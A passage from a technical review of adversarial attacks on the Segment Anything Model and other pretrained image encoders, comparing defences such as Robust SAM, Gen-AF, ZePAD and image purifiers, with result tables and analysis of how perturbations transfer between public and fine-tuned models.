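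ASAM was designed to segment ordinary images better, and Li and colleagues report scores only on clean images. When they tuned SAM on standard PGD perturbations for comparison, its clean mean IoU fell by about 20 points. ASAM keeps Meta's image encoder, so a perturbation computed on public SAM damages ASAM's embedding exactly as much. The vectors ASAM tunes in the decoder would have to recover the right mask from that damaged embedding, which Li and colleagues did not test. They also apply the method to HQ-SAM and SAM-Adapter in *Supplementary Material for ASAM* (2024), but a developer who replaces the decoder, as SAM-Road's did, loses the tuned vectors.

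Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) did set out to resist attacks in *Robust SAM*, which is unrelated to RobustMedSAM. They built an attack that works for both click and box prompts. To find which of the 256 channels in SAM's image embedding matter most, they set each one to zero in turn and measured how much the mask changed. The attack targets the channels that rank among the five most important for both kinds of prompt, using 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. They then trained SAM to produce the correct masks from the attacked images, changing only 512 parameters.

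The 512 numbers belong to the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder, which compress its features. A singular value decomposition splits the weights of such a layer into three matrices:

$$W = U P V^{\top}$$

The columns of V are input patterns, the columns of U are the corresponding output patterns, and the diagonal entries of P determine how strongly the layer passes each pattern on. Long and colleagues trained only P. If a layer passes on two patterns with strengths 5 and 0.5, a perturbation that adds 1 to each pattern in the input changes the output by 5 and 0.5. Lowering the first strength to 2 through training reduces the larger change from 5 to 2, but it also weakens any useful signal in that pattern by the same proportion. The method can strengthen or weaken patterns but cannot replace them, which limits both the repair and the damage to SAM's normal behaviour.

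The table gives the mean IoU of SAM and Robust SAM on clean images and under the cross-prompt attack.

| Images | Clean, click | Clean, box | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
| SA-1B | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

The defence recovered 24 to 29 points under this attack, and 20 to 29 points under attacks that target only clicks or only boxes. With boxes, the attacked model still had less than half of its clean accuracy, which had fallen by 6 to 20 points. The higher click scores on VOC and COCO probably have little to do with robustness. Long and colleagues trained on VOC masks, which may have taught the model which of several possible objects a click usually refers to.

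Their comparison also has rows named MedSAM, SAM-Adapter and SAM-LoRA. Each is SAM trained on the same adversarial images, updating only the weights that the named method would train, so these are not the medical and shadow models described above. The SAM-LoRA row is useful for developers because many already train LoRA matrices. Training them on adversarial images raised the score on VOC under the cross-prompt attack from 6.4 to 27.0, but lowered the clean score with boxes on SA-1B from 94.0 to 58.0. Training the whole encoder and decoder left a clean box score of only 8.6 on SA-1B, which Long and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their learning rate of 0.001 may also have been too high for a pre-trained encoder.

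The Robust SAM paper compares all these models on fixed sets of adversarial images and reports no attack recomputed on a defended model. If the images were computed on the original SAM, the test resembles the transfer setting, because the attacker holds the public weights and the victim is a slightly altered copy. It differs in that the victim had trained on this kind of perturbation and still did SAM's own task. Nobody has reported an attack test on a model like SAMed fine-tuned from Robust SAM. Such a model would keep the 512 new values, but all its transformer layers would start from Meta's weights. A perturbation that disturbs every layer, as UMI-GRAT's does, would therefore reach the layers with the new values at nearly full strength.

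### Adversarial fine-tuning

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) addresses the developer's side of the problem. It assumes an attacker who has a public encoder and some unrelated images, knows nothing about the victim's task, and computes one universal perturbation. The setting is close to that of Xia and colleagues, except that the victims are image classifiers and the attacker does not need the target image in advance.

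Zhou and colleagues first tried existing defences on a ResNet18 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which they adapted to recognise traffic signs. Adversarial training of the last layer alone left the average success rate of two attacks above 50%. Because the encoder is frozen, the attacker has nearly the whole victim model, and one small layer cannot compensate for that. The same reasoning applies to developers who freeze SAM's encoder and train a prediction head on its output. Retraining the output layers also did not stop the perturbation in the tests of Universal Concept Disruption, the attack on SAM 3.

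Pruning, which removes the least important weights, helped slightly only after at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the encoder, left the average attack success rate above 50%. This makes the result for MobileSAM, which imitates SAM's encoder, less encouraging.

Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. In the first, the developer perturbs the training images with PGD and trains on them, with a very small learning rate for the encoder and a normal one for the classifier. An added penalty keeps the images in the same relative positions in feature space:

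$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[W^c_{ij}\log\frac{W^c_{ij}}{W^a_{ij}}+\left(1-W^c_{ij}\right)\log\frac{1-W^c_{ij}}{1-W^a_{ij}}\right]$$

Here L_adv is the classification loss on the perturbed images. W_ij measures how far image i is from image j relative to its distances from the other images, with c for the clean images and a for the perturbed ones. If W is 0.5 for a pair of images both before and after the perturbation, the pair adds nothing. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the pair adds 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log(2/3) = 0.144. The encoder therefore learns to keep the relative distances between perturbed images close to those between their clean versions.

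In the second stage, the developer perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and records how much the adversarial loss rises. Layers that barely affect the loss contribute little to robustness, so the developer trains these on clean images to regain accuracy and freezes the rest.

Gen-AF changes the encoder where perturbations do the most damage, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes it only as the new task requires. In terms of Proposition 1, Gen-AF deliberately makes the victim's gradient differ from the one the attacker can compute. Its small learning rate alone would not give this protection. SAM-Road's encoder was also trained with a small learning rate, but only on clean images, and the attacks on it succeeded.

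In the published description, the formula for L_adv takes the minimum over perturbations, which would mean training on the least harmful one, although PGD searches for the most harmful. The pseudocode also computes the perturbed images only once, before training starts. Standard adversarial training recomputes them as the model changes, so that the model also has to withstand attacks on its current weights. Computing them once is faster and may be enough against an attacker who has only the public encoder, but it prepares the model poorly for an attacker who adapts.

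Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF against five universal attacks, using encoders trained on CIFAR10 with ten methods. Averaged over the encoders and six classification tasks, the defended models were 75% to 85% accurate under each attack, but accuracy for individual combinations of encoder, task and attack ranged from 14% to almost 100%. Some scores under attack are higher than the clean accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models in the same study. With one encoder trained on ImageNet, for example, ordinary fine-tuning gave 65.0% accuracy on clean animal photographs, and Gen-AF gave 91.1% on attacked ones. An attack should not raise accuracy, so either Gen-AF was also a better way to train on this task or the two scores are not comparable.

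Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), who developed a rival method, describe a clearer trade-off in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*. By their account, Gen-AF raises accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% and lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their alternative, ZePAD, avoids this loss by using three encoders:

- Two are public encoders that different training methods produced. The developer fine-tunes both on adversarial images, with a loss much like Gen-AF's.
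- The third is an encoder that the developer trains on clean images from the task.

Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights their predictions by confidence. This assumes that a network is more confident about images that resemble its training data. The third encoder should be the most confident about a clean traffic sign, but a perturbed sign should lower its confidence so that the other two determine the result. The model has fewer of the public encoder's weaknesses because two of its encoders were trained against perturbations and the third shares no weights with any public model.

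Clean accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose with ZePAD. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, the average rose from 93.3% to 93.6% on CIFAR10 and from 66.4% to 94.6% on house numbers. Lei and colleagues also report gains in accuracy under attack, the largest above 73%. The jump on house numbers shows that much of the clean improvement comes from having enough labelled data to train a good encoder from the task alone. Developers usually choose SAM because they lack such data, as with SAMed and SAM-Road.

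ZePAD would be hard to apply to SAM for other reasons too. Using three encoders of SAM's size would roughly triple the computation, because the encoder accounts for nearly all of it. SAM's three encoder sizes would be a poor source of diversity, since perturbations transfer well between some of them. A segmenter also makes a decision for every pixel, so the developer would need a rule for combining confidences across a mask.

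Gen-AF's tests and ZePAD's threat model both concern classification, with attackers who craft perturbations on a public encoder and do not imitate the defence, so neither covers segmentation models fine-tuned from SAM. Adversarial fine-tuning does not depend on classification, though, and a developer could try it on SAMed with perturbations that UMI-GRAT computes on SAM. The test would be informative only if it also included attacks computed on an adversarially fine-tuned copy of SAM.

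### Cleaning the image first

Filtering or compressing the image would be the easiest defence, since it requires no retraining. Zhou and colleagues applied 19 kinds of image change to the inputs of their traffic-sign classifier, including noise, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Even at the highest level, one of their two attacks kept a success rate above 40% under every change, and the other stayed above 55% under every change except Gaussian blur. Artificial fog and snow also cut accuracy on clean images by more than half on average, even at the mildest level, though no developer would choose them as a defence.

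The loss of accuracy may be smaller for medical models, since the fully fine-tuned versions of MedSAM and SAM-Med2D lost little in the corruption tests of Cui and colleagues. A hospital could perhaps tolerate mild blurring, but those tests do not show whether blurring would remove an adversarial perturbation.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that anticipate the image being cleaned. The study placed eight "purifiers" in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Three were simple filters or JPEG compression, and five were diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, and had a budget of only 4. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong, out of those it had classified correctly before the attack.

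| Purifier | Attack that ignores purifiers | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| Five diffusion purifiers | 5.0 to 24.8 | 58.0 to 91.2 |

The adaptive attack, PGDTransfer, is plain PGD with one fast diffusion purifier built into the surrogate. It averages the gradient over several random runs of the purifier, so the perturbation has to survive purification in general. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image and worked against every purifier tested, none of which the attacker had used.

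The attacker is in a similar position to someone attacking Grounded SAM, where the encoder is public and only the processing is unknown. In SAMed and SAM-Road, fine-tuning has also changed the encoder, so cleaning could help more there. In either case, the first column of the table is a poor guide to how well a purifier protects a model, because an attacker can easily add a cleaning step to the surrogate.

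### Does a robust encoder make a better surrogate?

If Meta or someone else released a robust SAM, attackers could download it too. Perturbations computed on a robust model might even transfer better, because robust models tend to rely on features that many models use, such as an animal's head or legs, while ordinary models rely more on fine texture specific to each model.

Awad and colleagues trained 36 image classifiers with and without adversarial training, and used small models as surrogates to attack larger ones. The attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image, and had a budget of 16. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, which on clean images was about 78% for ordinary victims and 64% for robust ones.

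| Surrogate | Ordinary victim | Robust victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Robust | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Attacks built on robust surrogates did more damage to both robust and non-robust victims, and most of all to robust ones. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects the model that receives it but can make all the others easier to attack.

Despite the averages, the ordinary surrogate produced stronger attacks when it was closely related to the victim and the victim was also an ordinary model. Perturbations from an ordinary ViT-Tiny reduced an ordinary ViT-Base to 33.90% accuracy, while those from a robust ViT-Tiny reduced it to 39.45%. Two pairs of convolutional networks showed the same pattern. SAMed and SAM-Road are even more closely related to SAM than the surrogates and victims in these tests are to each other, because they started from its weights.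 Releasing a robust SAM would therefore probably not help anyone attack models already built on the original.

The robust ViT-Base kept 48.30% accuracy against attacks made with the ordinary ViT-Tiny, but only 6.90% against attacks made with the robust ViT-Tiny. An attacker who used the original SAM against a model built on the robust release would do much less damage, but switching to the robust SAM would restore the attack's strength.

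The attacks in this study used a perturbation budget of 16, eight times the budget of 2 used to train the robust models. Wang and colleagues argue that a budget of 16 overestimates transfer, because it can damage an image enough to confuse models that have little in common. In their tests with this budget, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled four ordinary classifiers on an average of 78.5% of images.

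With a budget of 4, most of this transfer disappeared. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and those from the robust one fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Perturbations transferred between robust classifiers of different designs fooled them on an average of 5.8% of images. Attacks on SAM usually have a budget of 10, which is between those used in the two studies, and neither study shows how a robust SAM would behave at 10.

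The closest parallel to fine-tuning from SAM comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues attacked a system whose image encoder was either CLIP, a public encoder from OpenAI, or one of three robust encoders that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned from CLIP. One of these, FARE, is partly the work of Croce and Hein and reverses the idea of their attack on SAM by training the encoder to keep the features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, again with a budget of 4.

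| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

The first row is the best evidence so far that adversarial fine-tuning can protect a model from attacks made with the public model it came from. The attacker had the original CLIP weights, just as someone attacking SAMed would have SAM's, and the attack barely transferred. But it was plain PGD on the system's answers, and a stronger attack on the encoder's features, with a budget of 10, might transfer better.

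In the other rows, perturbations computed on FARE succeeded against SimCLIP on 11.6% of images, almost as often as perturbations computed on SimCLIP itself (12.8%). A developer who hardens a private model with a published recipe should therefore assume that an adaptive attacker can apply the same recipe to the public encoder and get a similar surrogate. In these tests, an attacker with such a surrogate still succeeded on fewer than one image in eight.
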